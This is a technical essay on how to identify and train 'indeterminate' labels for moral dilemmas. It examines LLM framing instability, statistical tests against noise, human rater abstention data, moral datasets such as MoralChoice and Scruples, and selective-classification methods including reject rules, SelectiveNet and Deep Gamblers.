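Verdicts also changed when the story stayed the same and only the instructions differed. On 100 original posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared their usual format, in which the model gives a verdict and then explains it, with three others. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, moving the instructions into the system message (where developers put standing instructions) changed 22.5%, and giving the model the post with no instructions changed 55.0%.

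They conclude that format matters more than anything else they varied. This may be right for the bare post, but the 55.0% includes an unknown amount of measurement error. Models replied to bare posts with free-form advice, and GPT-4.1-mini inferred a verdict from it. Two people also classified 59 replies. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with one of them on 47.5% of these replies and with the other on 55.9%, while the two people agreed with each other on 67.8%.

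The conclusion doesn't follow for the two milder changes. The 100 posts in the format test were divided equally among four verdicts, as judged by GPT-4.1. In the full collection, "other party at fault" made up 55.6% of verdicts and was by far the most stable. The format test therefore had a much larger share of fragile cases than the point-of-view test, so the similar flip rates (about 23% and 24%) suggest that the milder format changes have a smaller effect than the point-of-view changes.

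Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference to how consistent their verdicts were across formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats on 67.8% of cases without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek's standard model did so on 58.6% of cases and its reasoning model on 61.3%.

If every format counted as a frame, a developer might have to call most of these dilemmas unstable. It seems better to measure the effect of wording within the one format users will see, and to report the effect of format separately. A large format effect is often a reason to repair the prompt before drawing conclusions about the moral question.

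### The fragility of "no one is at fault"

Verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped most often, but Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the rate as 30.2% in one passage and 54.0% in two others. The higher figure appears alongside rates of 50.6% for "everyone at fault", 29.8% for "narrator at fault" and 8.9% for "other party at fault". These rates can't all describe the full set of rewordings. "Other party at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, so even if all the rest flipped only 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be about 18% (ignoring the rare requests for more information), but the reported rate is 12.4%. The 30.2% figure is compatible with that overall rate, so it is more believable. "No one at fault" is the most fragile verdict in every passage, so its ranking doesn't depend on which figure is correct.

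In one post, the narrator had tried to nudge his girlfriend away from caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models gave the verdict "no one at fault". All three verdicts changed to blaming the narrator when the closing question "Am I the asshole" was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

An "indeterminate" class would also attract cases that lie between blaming one side and blaming the other, where a small change in framing can change the output. A model might then answer "indeterminate" under one wording and give a confident verdict under the next, which is the fault the class was meant to fix. If the class covers only a small share of items, it may also lose them to more common verdicts. When verdicts flipped, they mostly moved towards "other party at fault", which van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute to its being the most common verdict.

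It isn't direct evidence, though, because "no one is at fault" is a definite verdict. It means that everybody acted acceptably, which contradicts every verdict that blames somebody. A model could give that verdict unreliably and still recognise a question with no answer. The experiment also gave the models no "indeterminate" option.

The "missing information" answer was the closest option to abstention. Models chose it for 0.2% of the original posts when they had to explain first, 2.0% when the instructions were in the system message, and 21.0% when the prompt contained only the post. The 21.0% figure is probably too high, because the automatic classifier found no verdict in 40% of replies in the validation sample, while two human raters found none in 15–19%. Even half that figure would be about five times the system-message rate. How often a model withholds a verdict seems to depend heavily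 on whether the format pushes it to give one.

### Negated questions

Negation seems a simpler way to reframe a question, because only one word changes. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas this way. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model reads either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and has to agree or disagree. Agreeing with the first sentence or disagreeing with the second counts as approving of the robbery. Each model answered each version 30 times.

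Across all the dilemmas, four small models with openly available weights approved of the action 24% of the time with the "should" wording and 77% with "should not". Approval went from 25% to 34% among commercial models from US companies, and from 37% to 21% among a group of mostly commercial Chinese models. Answers to a single dilemma can shift much more than the average. On the robbery, approval among the US models rose from 40% to 98%.

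Two more versions of each dilemma mentioned the goal as well as the act, as in "save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store". Because these versions changed more than the negation, Elkins and Chun don't attribute their effects to negation alone. They then tested each of the 224 combinations of model and dilemma for differences between the four versions. After a correction for the number of tests, about 62% still showed a difference.

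Their summary score for a model is its highest approval rate across the versions minus its lowest. This score is above zero even when framing has no effect, because the approval rates still vary randomly. They measured this bias by simulating answers with no framing effect. Subtracting it reduced Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.18 to 0.07 and GPT-5.1's from 0.18 to 0.16. Every model still scored higher than in any of 2,000 simulations. Sampling randomness doesn't explain the effect either, since setting it to zero in seven of the models did not reduce their scores.

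"Should" and "should not" aren't exact opposites. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required can consistently reject both, and so can someone who thinks that nothing settles the question. The small models tended to reject both, agreeing with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time. Elkins and Chun attribute this to models ignoring the word "not". To check, they had people read 198 responses from across the 16 models. Only one said that the act was permissible but not required, and another 12 expressed uncertainty. This supports their explanation, but perhaps less than it seems to, because the models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving reasons, and most would then have defended their choice.

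The human readers also found that 39 of the 102 responses counted as approval did not approve of the act, including 25 that opposed it. A forced choice can therefore make a model look unstable when the format misrecords its settled view, or when it has no view. Automatic grading didn't solve this, because GPT-4o mini, used to grade the same responses, never chose the categories for uncertainty or refusal. A developer looking for candidates for an indeterminate class should offer a third answer during testing, or have people read a sample of the model's reasons.

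### Separating framing from noise

Suppose a developer tests 3,000 items in eight new frames each and flags every item whose verdict changes three or more times. Say each new answer has an 8% chance of differing from the original for reasons unrelated to framing. If the eight comparisons are independent, the number of changes $X$ on a stable item follows a binomial distribution, and

$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{8}{k}\,0.08^{k}\,0.92^{8-k} \approx 0.021.$$

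If framing affected none of the 3,000 items, about 63 would still reach the cutoff by chance. That might be tolerable if the developer had flagged 1,500 items, but if it had flagged only 150, up to 42% of them could be false positives.

The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Elkins and Chun used for their 224 tests. It limits the expected share of flagged items that are false positives, here to 5%. The developer calculates how likely each item's number of changes would be by chance and sorts the items from least to most likely. The developer then flags the first $k$ items, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th probability is no more than $0.05k/3000$. The cutoff depends on how many items show large numbers of changes.

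| Changes in eight frames | Probability by chance | Expected among 3,000 stable items | Items that must reach this count before it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.021 | 63 | 1,267 |
| 4 or more | 0.0022 | 6.6 | 133 |
| 5 or more | 0.00015 | 0.4 | 9 |
| 6 or more | 0.000006 | 0.02 | 1 |

A cutoff of three changes is enough only if more than two-fifths of all the items show at least three. In most collections the cutoff would be four or five. Even a cutoff of four, with eight frames, would catch an item whose verdict really changes in 30% of frames only 19% of the time. To catch such items without also flagging many stable ones, the developer needs more frames or several answers per frame.

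The calculation also assumes that the eight comparisons are independent, but they aren't if they all use the same original verdict. When that verdict is the unusual one, nearly every new frame will seem to have changed it. With two possible verdicts, an 8% chance that two answers differ means each answer departs from the item's usual one about 4% of the time. Accounting for unusual original verdicts raises the expected number of false items from 63 to about 135. Using the most common of three original answers, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did, lowers it to about 26.

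Assuming a single noise rate for all items causes a similar error. If half the items had 1% noise and the other half 15%, roughly the contrast between the easy and divisive kidney pairs, the average would still be 8%. But about 158 stable items would then change answer at least three times, almost all of them from the noisy half. These mistakes would be hard to spot because they would look like the difficult questions the developer expected to find. It is better to compare an item's answers across frames with repeated answers to the same item in one frame.

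Frames can also resemble one another. If three of the eight are third-person retellings written by the same model, changed answers under all three may reflect a single effect, and should count for less than changes under three unrelated rewordings. Reporting a flip rate for each type of frame shows whether the changes are concentrated in one type.

Correcting for chance doesn't show whether an effect is large enough to matter. With enough repeats, a rise from 2% to 5% would pass any of these tests, so whoever turns the scores into labels also has to decide how large an effect must be to count.

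### Frames that carry evidence

These measurements assume that the verdict should stay the same, but sometimes it should change. In one of the persuasive lines from the Reddit experiment, the narrator admits, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". Someone who has lost their temper over the same thing before has had a chance to do better, so the admission may make them more blameworthy. Adding such a line flipped 12.1% of verdicts, and some of those changes may have been right.

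Other lines are harder to classify. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" could be social pressure, but the narrator's friends may know things that the post leaves out. Narrators who insisted that they had done nothing wrong were blamed 1.9 percentage points more often. A model might be reacting to the tone, or it might be taking the sentence as a sign that the narrator isn't sorry. In one such rewrite, Gemini also deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", which removed the narrator's regret from the facts of the case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that answers that change with these lines may be reasonable responses to added information, and analyse them separately from the surface and point-of-view edits.

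Edits meant to be neutral aren't always neutral either. One surface edit took the narrator's height and weight out of a post about body image. A third-person retelling changed "my ex" to "their partner". Even a perfect third-person version changes who is telling the story, and readers have more reason to suspect that the worst parts are missing when someone describes their own quarrel than when a neutral narrator does. This can't fully explain the point-of-view effect, because verdicts moved from blaming one side towards blaming both or neither, rather than simply from blaming the narrator to blaming the other person.

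Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. They were much less consistent in spotting other, unintended changes. One found them in 19 posts and the other in 8, and the published agreement rate implies that they both flagged only one of the same posts. Checking only the core conflict is therefore not enough. Reviewers should compare the two versions side by side and say whether the specific difference would give a reasonable person grounds to change their verdict. They should do this before anyone sees the models' answers, because it is easy to invent a justification for a changed answer after seeing it. If the reviewers can't agree, the developer can drop the frame.

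Frames that carry evidence shouldn't count towards the flip rate, but they are still useful for testing whether a model responds to relevant facts. A model that never blames a narrator more after learning of repeated bad behaviour fails this test. If these frames counted towards the flip rate, items on which the model had correctly responded to new facts would look frame-unstable, and training it to answer "indeterminate" on them would teach it to disregard those facts.

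## Deciding which items get the indeterminate label

A developer can decide which items to label "indeterminate" in the training data by working from a list of frame-unstable items, identified by their flip rates. Alternatively, the developer can let human raters answer "I can't say" or "flip a coin" and apply the label wherever enough of them do.

Asking raters whether a question has an answer takes only one response from each. It can also find questions that people consistently say have no answer, which a test of instability would miss. But people decline to choose for many reasons, some unrelated to the question. Measuring how answers change across frames doesn't depend on how well raters know their own minds, which matters because philosophers who claimed stable opinions were no less affected by the wording. But this method takes several answers per person and doesn't explain why they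 change.

### What people mean by "flip a coin"

McElfresh and colleagues ran two surveys on what people do when they can decline to choose. In the first, participants saw 15 pairs of fictional patients who needed the same kidney, each described by age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. One group of 62 people could give the kidney to either patient or flip a coin, and a second group of 60 had to pick a patient. In every pair, the same patient got more votes in both groups. The table shows the total votes for these "majority patients" and for the others.

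| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin option | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |
| Coin option, 275 flips discarded | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Coin option, flips split in half | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |

Discarding the flips overstates the majority because it assumes that the people who flipped would have divided in the same way as the people who chose. If the flips are split evenly instead, the majority is understated, because this assumes the flippers had no leaning. About 71% of the flips would have to go to the majority patient to reproduce the forced result. The overstatement and the understatement are both statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the test seems to treat all the votes as independent even though each person cast 15, so the evidence is probably weaker than it looks.

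The counts for individual pairs show how much the totals hide.

| Pair | With the coin option: majority / minority / flips | Without it: majority / minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 / 5 / 26 | 38 / 22 |
| 4 | 40 / 13 / 9 | 42 / 18 |
| 6 | 55 / 0 / 7 | 57 / 3 |
| 10 | 22 / 5 / 35 | 54 / 6 |

(The paper prints 2 flips for pair 1, but the totals add up only if the number is 26.)

When people had to choose, nine in ten picked the same patient in Pair 10, yet that pair drew more flips than any other. Pair 4 divided people 42 to 18 and drew only nine flips. Across all 15 pairs, the correlation between the number of flips and the number of minority votes in the forced group is almost exactly zero. Fifteen pairs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer can't use disagreement as a substitute for asking people whether they are undecided, or the other way round.

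People who flipped seem to lean differently from pair to pair. To match the forced results, nearly all of the 35 flippers on pair 10 would have had to favour the majority patient, but only about a third of the 26 on pair 1. These estimates are rough, because different people made up the two groups, but they suggest that no fixed rule will convert flips back into verdicts.

McElfresh and colleagues describe a case like pair 10. Two patients are alike except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker when they must choose, but most would rather flip a coin when that is an option. They may think that one drink is a poor reason to let somebody die and that a coin is fairer. If so, they have judged that a coin flip is the right way to decide, and labelling the item "indeterminate" would misreport their view.

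### Competing explanations of indecision

In the second survey, McElfresh and colleagues tried to find out why people flip the coin. They gave 132 people 40 random pairs each, with the coin option, and gave another 132 people the same task without it. Of those who could flip, 26 never did, and the other 106 flipped at least once.

Each explanation became a rule with a threshold, $\lambda$. People might flip when the patients are too similar, when both seem good candidates, when both seem bad ones, or when each patient is better in some respects. McElfresh and colleagues also included a rule on which people flip when the patients are very *different*, for completeness. In all of them, a patient $i$ has an overall merit $u(i)$, which is the sum of the contributions $u_n(i)$ from age, drinking and dependents. Leaving out random error, somebody who follows the similarity rule flips when

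$$|u(i)-u(j)| < \lambda.$$

Somebody who follows the conflict rule looks for a patient who is better in every respect. For patient $i$, the smallest advantage over $j$ on any feature is

$$M_{ij} = \min_n\,[u_n(i)-u_n(j)],$$

and the person flips when both $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ are below $\lambda$.

Suppose patient A scores 6 for age, 1 for drinking and 5 for dependents, and patient B scores 4, 5 and 0. A leads by 12 to 9, so the similarity rule with a threshold of 1 favours A. But B is better on drinking, so the conflict rule with a threshold of 0 leads to a flip. If A instead scored 5, 4 and 5 and B scored 4.8, 3.8 and 4.8, the similarity rule would lead to a flip because A's lead is only 0.6, while the conflict rule would favour A because A is better on all three features.

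No single rule fitted everyone. The similarity rule was the best fit for 29 of the 106 people, the rule about two good candidates for 22, the rule about very different patients for 11, and the rule about two bad candidates for 8. The conflict rule was not the best fit for anyone. A neural network was the best fit for 30 people, but mostly because it memorised the answers used to train it. On the remaining answers, it typically did worse than random guessing. Two simpler baselines were the best fit for the other six people.

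McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people are indecisive for different reasons. That is plausible, but they fitted each person's rule to only 20 answers, and the different rules were about equally good at predicting the other 20. The similarity rule typically gave a probability of about 43% to the answer a person chose, and the rule about two good candidates gave 44%, compared with 33% for guessing among three answers. With differences this small, the best-fitting rule would vary from person to person even if everybody followed the same rule.

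They also take the first survey as evidence against the assumption that people flip a coin only when the patients seem nearly equal. The survey is good evidence against counting half the flips toward each patient, but it doesn't show that the patients seemed far apart. If everyone notices that one patient drinks slightly less but thinks the difference is too small to matter, they will all flip when they can and all pick the patient who drinks less when they can't. The similarity rule therefore predicts the pattern on pair 10.

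It is useful to ask people who flip for their reason. "These two are nearly the same" supports the label "tied", but "I don't want to be the one who decides" supports no label because it concerns the rater. McElfresh and colleagues cite earlier psychological work suggesting that this reluctance is common in moral choices.

### Whether a "no opinion" option invites people to skip the work

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a similar option, "no opinion." Some think that without it, people who have no opinion will make one up. Others think it tempts people who could work out their opinion to skip the effort, a behavior known in survey research as *satisficing*.

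Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested the two views with nine experiments in three household surveys. The "no opinion" option appealed most to people with the least education, whom the researchers took to have the weakest cognitive skills. They concluded that the option discouraged people from thinking and reduced the number of answers without improving the remaining ones. Many survey organisations leave the option out because of this work.

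The interviews took place around 1990, in person or by telephone. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, ran a preregistered online experiment with 4,810 Americans, who said whether they supported or opposed eight policies. A random half also saw "don't know" as an answer, and they gave no opinion 15% of the time. The other half could skip any question but did so only 10 times in 19,240. So a developer who wants to find the items raters can't judge has to show them a "don't know" option, because relying on raters to skip those items will reveal almost none of them.

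Their results partly support both sides. People who gave an opinion were surer of it when they had been offered a "don't know" option, and the difference was largest on the estate tax. On that question, people who knew little about politics split about evenly without the option, as they would if many were guessing. With it, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Among better-informed people, the option raised non-answers by about ten percentage points but barely changed the balance of opinion on most issues, as one would expect if many of them had opinions but didn't give them, to save effort.

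The differences between issues make "don't know" rates awkward to use for moral labels. "Don't know" was most popular on the estate tax, at 38.5%, and on capital gains tax, at 20%. On the other six issues, including abortion, the rate was between about 6% and 13%, and 98% of the people who gave an opinion on abortion felt fairly or extremely sure of it. A developer who labelled these questions by their "don't know" rates would therefore withhold a verdict on the estate tax before abortion. People seem to choose the option on questions they know little about. These were mostly questions of public policy, though, and a short moral scenario supplies its own facts, so lack of information probably matters less there. The wish to save effort could matter just as much in both. It can't explain all of the coin flips in the kidney survey, because raters trying to save effort would have no reason to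 flip five times as often on pair 10 as on pair 6.

### Disagreement between people and instability within a person

Suppose 100 raters answer "yes" or "no" to whether the act in each of three items is permissible, once in each of two frames. For simplicity, assume that only the frame can change a rater's answer to an item.

| Item | First frame | Second frame | Pooled votes | Raters who switch |
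|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 yes, 50 no | 50 yes, 50 no | 100 yes, 100 no | 0 |
| B | 100 yes | 100 no | 100 yes, 100 no | 100 |
| C | 50 yes, 50 no | 50 yes, 50 no | 100 yes, 100 no | 100 |

Suppose 100 people judge two items, each under two framings. On item A, 50 people say yes both times and 50 say no both times, so they disagree with one another but the framing doesn't change their answers. On item B, everyone says yes under the first framing and no under the second. A dataset that stores only the pooled votes records a 50/50 split for both items, even though only the answers to B change with the framing.

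A dataset that uses only the first frame leads to a worse mistake. A then looks doubtful and B looks unanimous, so the developer may group B with the clearest cases and train the model to answer it with full confidence.

Keeping separate totals for each frame solves the problem for B but not for C. In C, equal numbers of raters switch in opposite directions, so the totals match those for A. As in the framing experiments, distinguishing A from C requires answers from the same people in both frames, so the dataset has to record who gave each answer.

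The model should also treat these items differently. On item A, it could report that people are divided and explain what each side thinks. Labelling A "indeterminate" would imply that both groups are mistaken, and as Dworkin argued, disagreement alone doesn't justify that conclusion. B and C have no settled majority or minority view to report, so withholding a verdict makes more sense for them.

### Ambiguity labels in existing moral datasets

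*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each. It labels 687 of them "low-ambiguity" because one action is clearly preferred, as when a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. The other 680 are "high-ambiguity", with neither action clearly preferred, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die. A language model generated the scenarios, and people then filtered, edited and annotated them (Shi and Scherrer, 2024, *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*).

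"Neither action is clearly preferred" could describe either item A or item B. Later users have also read it differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes the high-ambiguity scenarios as choices between two unfavourable actions, one of which is closer to common sense. In one example, a driver has badly injured a deer and can leave it or kill it to end its pain. On that reading, many of these items have a better answer, and training a model to call them all "indeterminate" would be a mistake.

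Scherrer and colleagues did separate two kinds of uncertainty, but in the models they surveyed and not in the labels. They put each scenario to a model in six forms, made from three answer formats and two orders of the actions. The entropy of the pooled answers then has two parts:

$$H_{\text{pooled}} = H_{\text{within}} + D_{\text{between}}.$$

$H_{\text{within}}$ is the average entropy of the answers to a single form, and $D_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the answers differ from form to form. (The paper reports $D_{\text{between}}$ as a consistency score, $1 - D_{\text{between}}$.) Two models can both have pooled answers split 50/50 but differ on these measures. If a model picks each action half the time in every form, $H_{\text{within}}$ is 1 bit and $D_{\text{between}}$ is 0. If it always picks the first action in three forms and always picks the second in the other three, $H_{\text{within}}$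 is 0 and $D_{\text{between}}$ is 1 bit.

A developer could compute the same two numbers when assigning labels, but would need different frames. The six forms change how the model has to answer but keep the description of the scenario the same, so they can't show whether a verdict depends on that description.

Most of the 28 models were uncertain on the high-ambiguity scenarios. But GPT-4, two Claude models and a Google model had clear preferences that stayed the same across the six question forms, and they largely agreed with each other. Shi and Scherrer suggest that training on human preferences may have produced this pattern. These models date from 2023, but the labelling problem remains. If a developer labelled as indeterminate only the items on which a model wavers, the model would keep its confident answers on these scenarios, whether or not they are justified.

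Sometimes an item's label doesn't affect which answers a model can give. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) used scenarios from both halves of MoralChoice to measure how often two models pick the same action. The models had to answer A or B, so they could not call a scenario indeterminate.

Datasets built from Reddit have a label that looks closer to abstention, "need more info". Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 626,714 judgments on 32,766 posts from r/AmItheAsshole for *Scruples*. In the part of the data where they reported frequencies, "need more info" made up 2.1% of judgments, compared with 8.9% for "nobody is wrong" and 4.8% for "everyone is wrong". But a question that needs more information may have a clear answer once the narrator replies. The 2.1% is also a poor guide to how often readers were unsure, because readers with no verdict can scroll past without commenting.

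Scruples labels each post with whichever judgment got the most votes, so a label with 2.1% of the votes will rarely win. The median post has only eight votes. Even if people overall are evenly split between two verdicts, eight voters will produce a majority of 6–2 or larger 29% of the time, so many divided posts will look fairly settled. More votes would not show whether the verdict depends on how the story is told, because each post appears only in the narrator's own words.

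Lourie and colleagues do publish the vote counts, and they recommend training on those instead of the winning label. They point out that a prediction of 0.5 for a verdict could mean that half of people would choose it, or that it's equally likely that everyone or no one would. To distinguish these cases, they have the model output a positive number $\alpha$ for each verdict. With two verdicts, the pairs (50, 50) and (0.5, 0.5) both predict an even split on average, but (50, 50) means the votes will probably divide about equally, while (0.5, 0.5) means most people will probably agree, with either verdict equally likely to win. This separates disagreement from the model's uncertainty, but it would still treat items A and C alike.

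In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) reduced the five Reddit judgments to "right" or "wrong" by majority, which left no label for "need more info". They acknowledge that this oversimplifies the dilemmas.

Scruples also contains 10,000 pairs of actions, and crowd workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. Lourie and colleagues screened the workers by how much they agreed with others. This removes careless raters, but it may also remove people who hold minority views or are torn, which would make the dataset understate disagreement.

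### When the two sources disagree

Some items will draw many "I can't say" answers even though people give the same verdict in every frame when they have to choose. Pair 10 may be one, though nobody tested it in several frames. "Indeterminate" is a poor label for such an item unless raters say that nothing settles the question. If they think the difference is real but too small to act on, the model can report that difference and add that a coin flip would be reasonable.

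On other items, people will give confident verdicts that change with the wording, as the philosophers did on the disease item. The frame test should count for more on these items, because the raters can't see what is influencing their answers. Their answers after seeing both versions side by side can then guide the label, which would be the program they settle on, "indeterminate" if they agree that neither is better, or "no verdict" if they remain unsure.

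The indeterminate label should depend on whether people's verdicts change with framing, rather than the model's. If people give the same answer in both frames and the model doesn't, the inconsistency is the model's error. Labelling the item "indeterminate" would teach the model to withhold a verdict it should learn, and the label would be out of date as soon as a better model answered consistently. Testing people is expensive, since 3,000 items, ten raters and two frames require 60,000 judgments before any are repeated to measure the noise floor. A developer can use the model's changes of answer to choose which items to show people first, but should also include a random sample of items on which the model was stable. Without that sample, the developer would never find the questions on which people's answers change and the model's don't.

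## An extra class, a reject rule or a learned selector

Once the items have labels, the developer has to choose how the model will withhold a verdict. For example, a classifier might read a moral scenario and assign probabilities to "wrong" and "permissible" that sum to 1. Training adjusts it to reduce a *loss*, a number that is high when the classifier does badly on labelled examples. The developer can add "indeterminate" as a third class, leave the classifier as it is and have the system discard low-confidence verdicts, or train a selector alongside the classifier to filter which verdicts the user sees.

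### Adding an indeterminate class

With a third class, the classifier outputs three probabilities that add up to 1. The usual loss for an item with label $y$ is the cross-entropy,

$$L = -\ln p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the label is "indeterminate" and the classifier gave it 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gave it 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training treats "indeterminate" like any other answer, so the classifier can be 90% confident that an item is indeterminate, and it can be confidently mistaken about that too.

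The classifier learns the "indeterminate" class only from labelled items. Suppose testing people on 3,000 items yields 300 indeterminate ones, most of them gambles with lives, like the disease item. The classifier may learn that gambles with lives are indeterminate and miss borderline cases such as Darryl looking away in the park. Every frame of an item also needs the label. If only the "die" version of the disease item has it, the classifier may learn to connect "indeterminate" with the word "die".

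### Rejecting low-confidence verdicts

A reject rule needs no examples of indeterminate items. The developer trains the two-verdict classifier with the same cross-entropy loss, and the system then releases the more probable verdict only if its probability is above a cut-off. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, express Chow's rule in terms of a cost of $c$ for abstaining and 1 for a wrong answer. The system should abstain when the top probability is $1-c$ or less. If $c$ is 0.2, a verdict with a 70% chance of being right has an expected cost of 0.3, so the system should abstain.

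The rule relies on the classifier's probabilities, which are often inaccurate in neural networks. But it only needs to know which side of the cut-off they fall on. Charoenphakdee and colleagues therefore train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each verdict. With $c$ at 0.2, one decides whether the probability of "wrong" is above 0.8 and the other does the same for "permissible". The system abstains when both answers are no. For an item with label $y$, the loss is

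$$L = c\,\phi(g_y) + (1-c)\sum_{y' \neq y}\phi(-g_{y'}),$$

where $g_y$ is the score for verdict $y$ and $\phi$ is a penalty that typically shrinks as the number inside it grows. At $c = 0.2$, supporting an incorrect verdict carries four times the weight of failing to support the correct one.

A reject rule can't distinguish an unanswerable item from a hard one, however well the developer estimates the probabilities. For example, someone in a long story may have broken a promise only if six events happened in a certain order. The question has an answer, but a weak classifier may give each verdict a probability of 0.5. It may do the same on the disease item and on an item that divides people evenly whatever the wording, so the rule abstains on all three. A classifier with the extra class could distinguish the promise story from the disease item by giving the story 0.48 for "wrong", 0.46 for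 "permissible" and 0.06 for "indeterminate", and the disease item 0.06, 0.06 and 0.88.

### Training a selector with the classifier

A reject rule comes into play only after training. Several groups hoped that a network would abstain better if it learned to classify and abstain at the same time. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), an overview of the field, names SelectiveNet, from 2019, as the first attempt to do this by changing the network's architecture. As *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes it, SelectiveNet is a shared network with three outputs. One, $f$, gives the answer. Another, $g$, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether to release it. The third, $h$, practises the same task on every example, so that the shared part of the network doesn't learn only from the cases that $g$ keeps. For $m$ training examples, the loss is

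$$L = \alpha\left[\frac{\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)\,g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda \max(0,\,c-\bar g)^2\right] + \frac{1-\alpha}{m}\sum_i \ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

Here $c$ is the target coverage, not the cost of abstaining, and $\bar g$ is the average of $g$. The fraction is the average loss on the released answers, which $g$ can reduce by dropping examples that $f$ gets wrong. The squared term penalises the network when coverage falls below the target. Without it, $g$ could keep a handful of easy examples and drop the rest. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ weight the different parts.

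Deep Gamblers, also from 2019, adds an abstention output that needs no labelled examples of its own. The network acts like a gambler who divides a stake between the possible answers and a reserve, $p_R$. A bet on the correct answer pays $o$ times the amount staked, and the loss is

$$L = -\ln(o\,p_y + p_R).$$

Suppose $o$ is 1.5. If "wrong" and "permissible" are equally likely, betting half on each always returns 0.75 of the stake, while keeping the whole stake in reserve returns all of it. If "wrong" is the label 90% of the time, the best strategy is to bet 0.7 of the stake on it and keep 0.3 in reserve.

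The deep abstaining classifier, which Thulasidasan and colleagues proposed in 2019 for data with unreliable labels, has a similar output. Its loss is

$$L = -(1-p_R)\ln\frac{p_y}{1-p_R} - \alpha\ln(1-p_R).$$

Raising $p_R$ reduces the loss on the answer but increases the second term. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the value of $p_R$ that minimizes the total loss is zero when 95% of the labels on similar items agree, about 0.08 when 90% agree, and 0.57 when they split evenly.

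Both methods add an output that looks like an indeterminate class but has a different meaning. In these calculations, the best $p_R$ depends only on how the verdict labels divide. The two-verdict classifier's top probability already contains that information, so a perfectly trained abstention output would add no information.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove a more general result in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. A developer can assign a loss to abstaining, cap the error rate among the answers given, or require a minimum coverage. In each case, an optimal system can use the best ordinary classifier and abstain when the expected loss of its answer is above a threshold, choosing at random when it is exactly at the threshold. When all mistakes are equally bad, the expected loss is 1 minus the top probability, so a jointly trained selector can't outperform a reject rule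 that uses the true probabilities. In practice, it can do better only by making up for a network's poor probability estimates.

### Learned selectors against plain confidence

Early results suggested that systems trained to abstain make fewer errors than a threshold on ordinary confidence. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) collected published error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. When each system answered for 90% of the photographs, the error rate was 2.89% with the threshold, 2.43% with SelectiveNet and 2.19% with Deep Gamblers. But these figures came from different papers, and part of Deep Gamblers' advantage came from classifying better, since its network also made fewer errors when it answered for every photograph (6.12% against 6.79%).

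*Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) used the same network design for every method and compared the share of photographs each could label at a target error rate of 2%. Ordinary confidence labeled 75.1%, Deep Gamblers 74.2% and SelectiveNet 73.0%. The paper's own method, which learns a separate region of confident inputs for each category, labeled 80.6%.

Feng and colleagues tested the selectors more directly in *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023). They took networks trained with these special losses and ranked the answers by the networks' classification scores instead of using the selectors. This worked better at every coverage and on every image dataset they tried, and it required no extra computation. They concluded that the special losses had produced better classifiers and that the selectors were limiting the systems' performance.

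Later work supports the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that plain confidence is the best available score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that correcting the confidence scores without changing their order can't change which items the system answers at a given coverage. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, temperature scaling, a standard correction, made the probabilities more accurate but barely improved selection. Averaging five separately trained networks improved selection most. The average can reorder the items because it contains information that a single network's score lacks.

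Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, reached a similar conclusion about language models. They compared TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to answer or abstain, with selection applied to the same starting model. At coverage $c$, they write the error rate among the answers as

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

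$r_0$ is the starting model's error rate with no abstention, and $G_{\text{ans}}$ measures how many errors training corrected, minus any new ones. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the starting model would have got wrong. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, $G_{\text{dis}}$ averaged 84.3% for TruthRL, 59.5% for a rule based on the probability of the model's answer, and 84.6% for a rule based on *semantic entropy*, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with $G_{\text{ans}}$ averaging about 5 percentage points.

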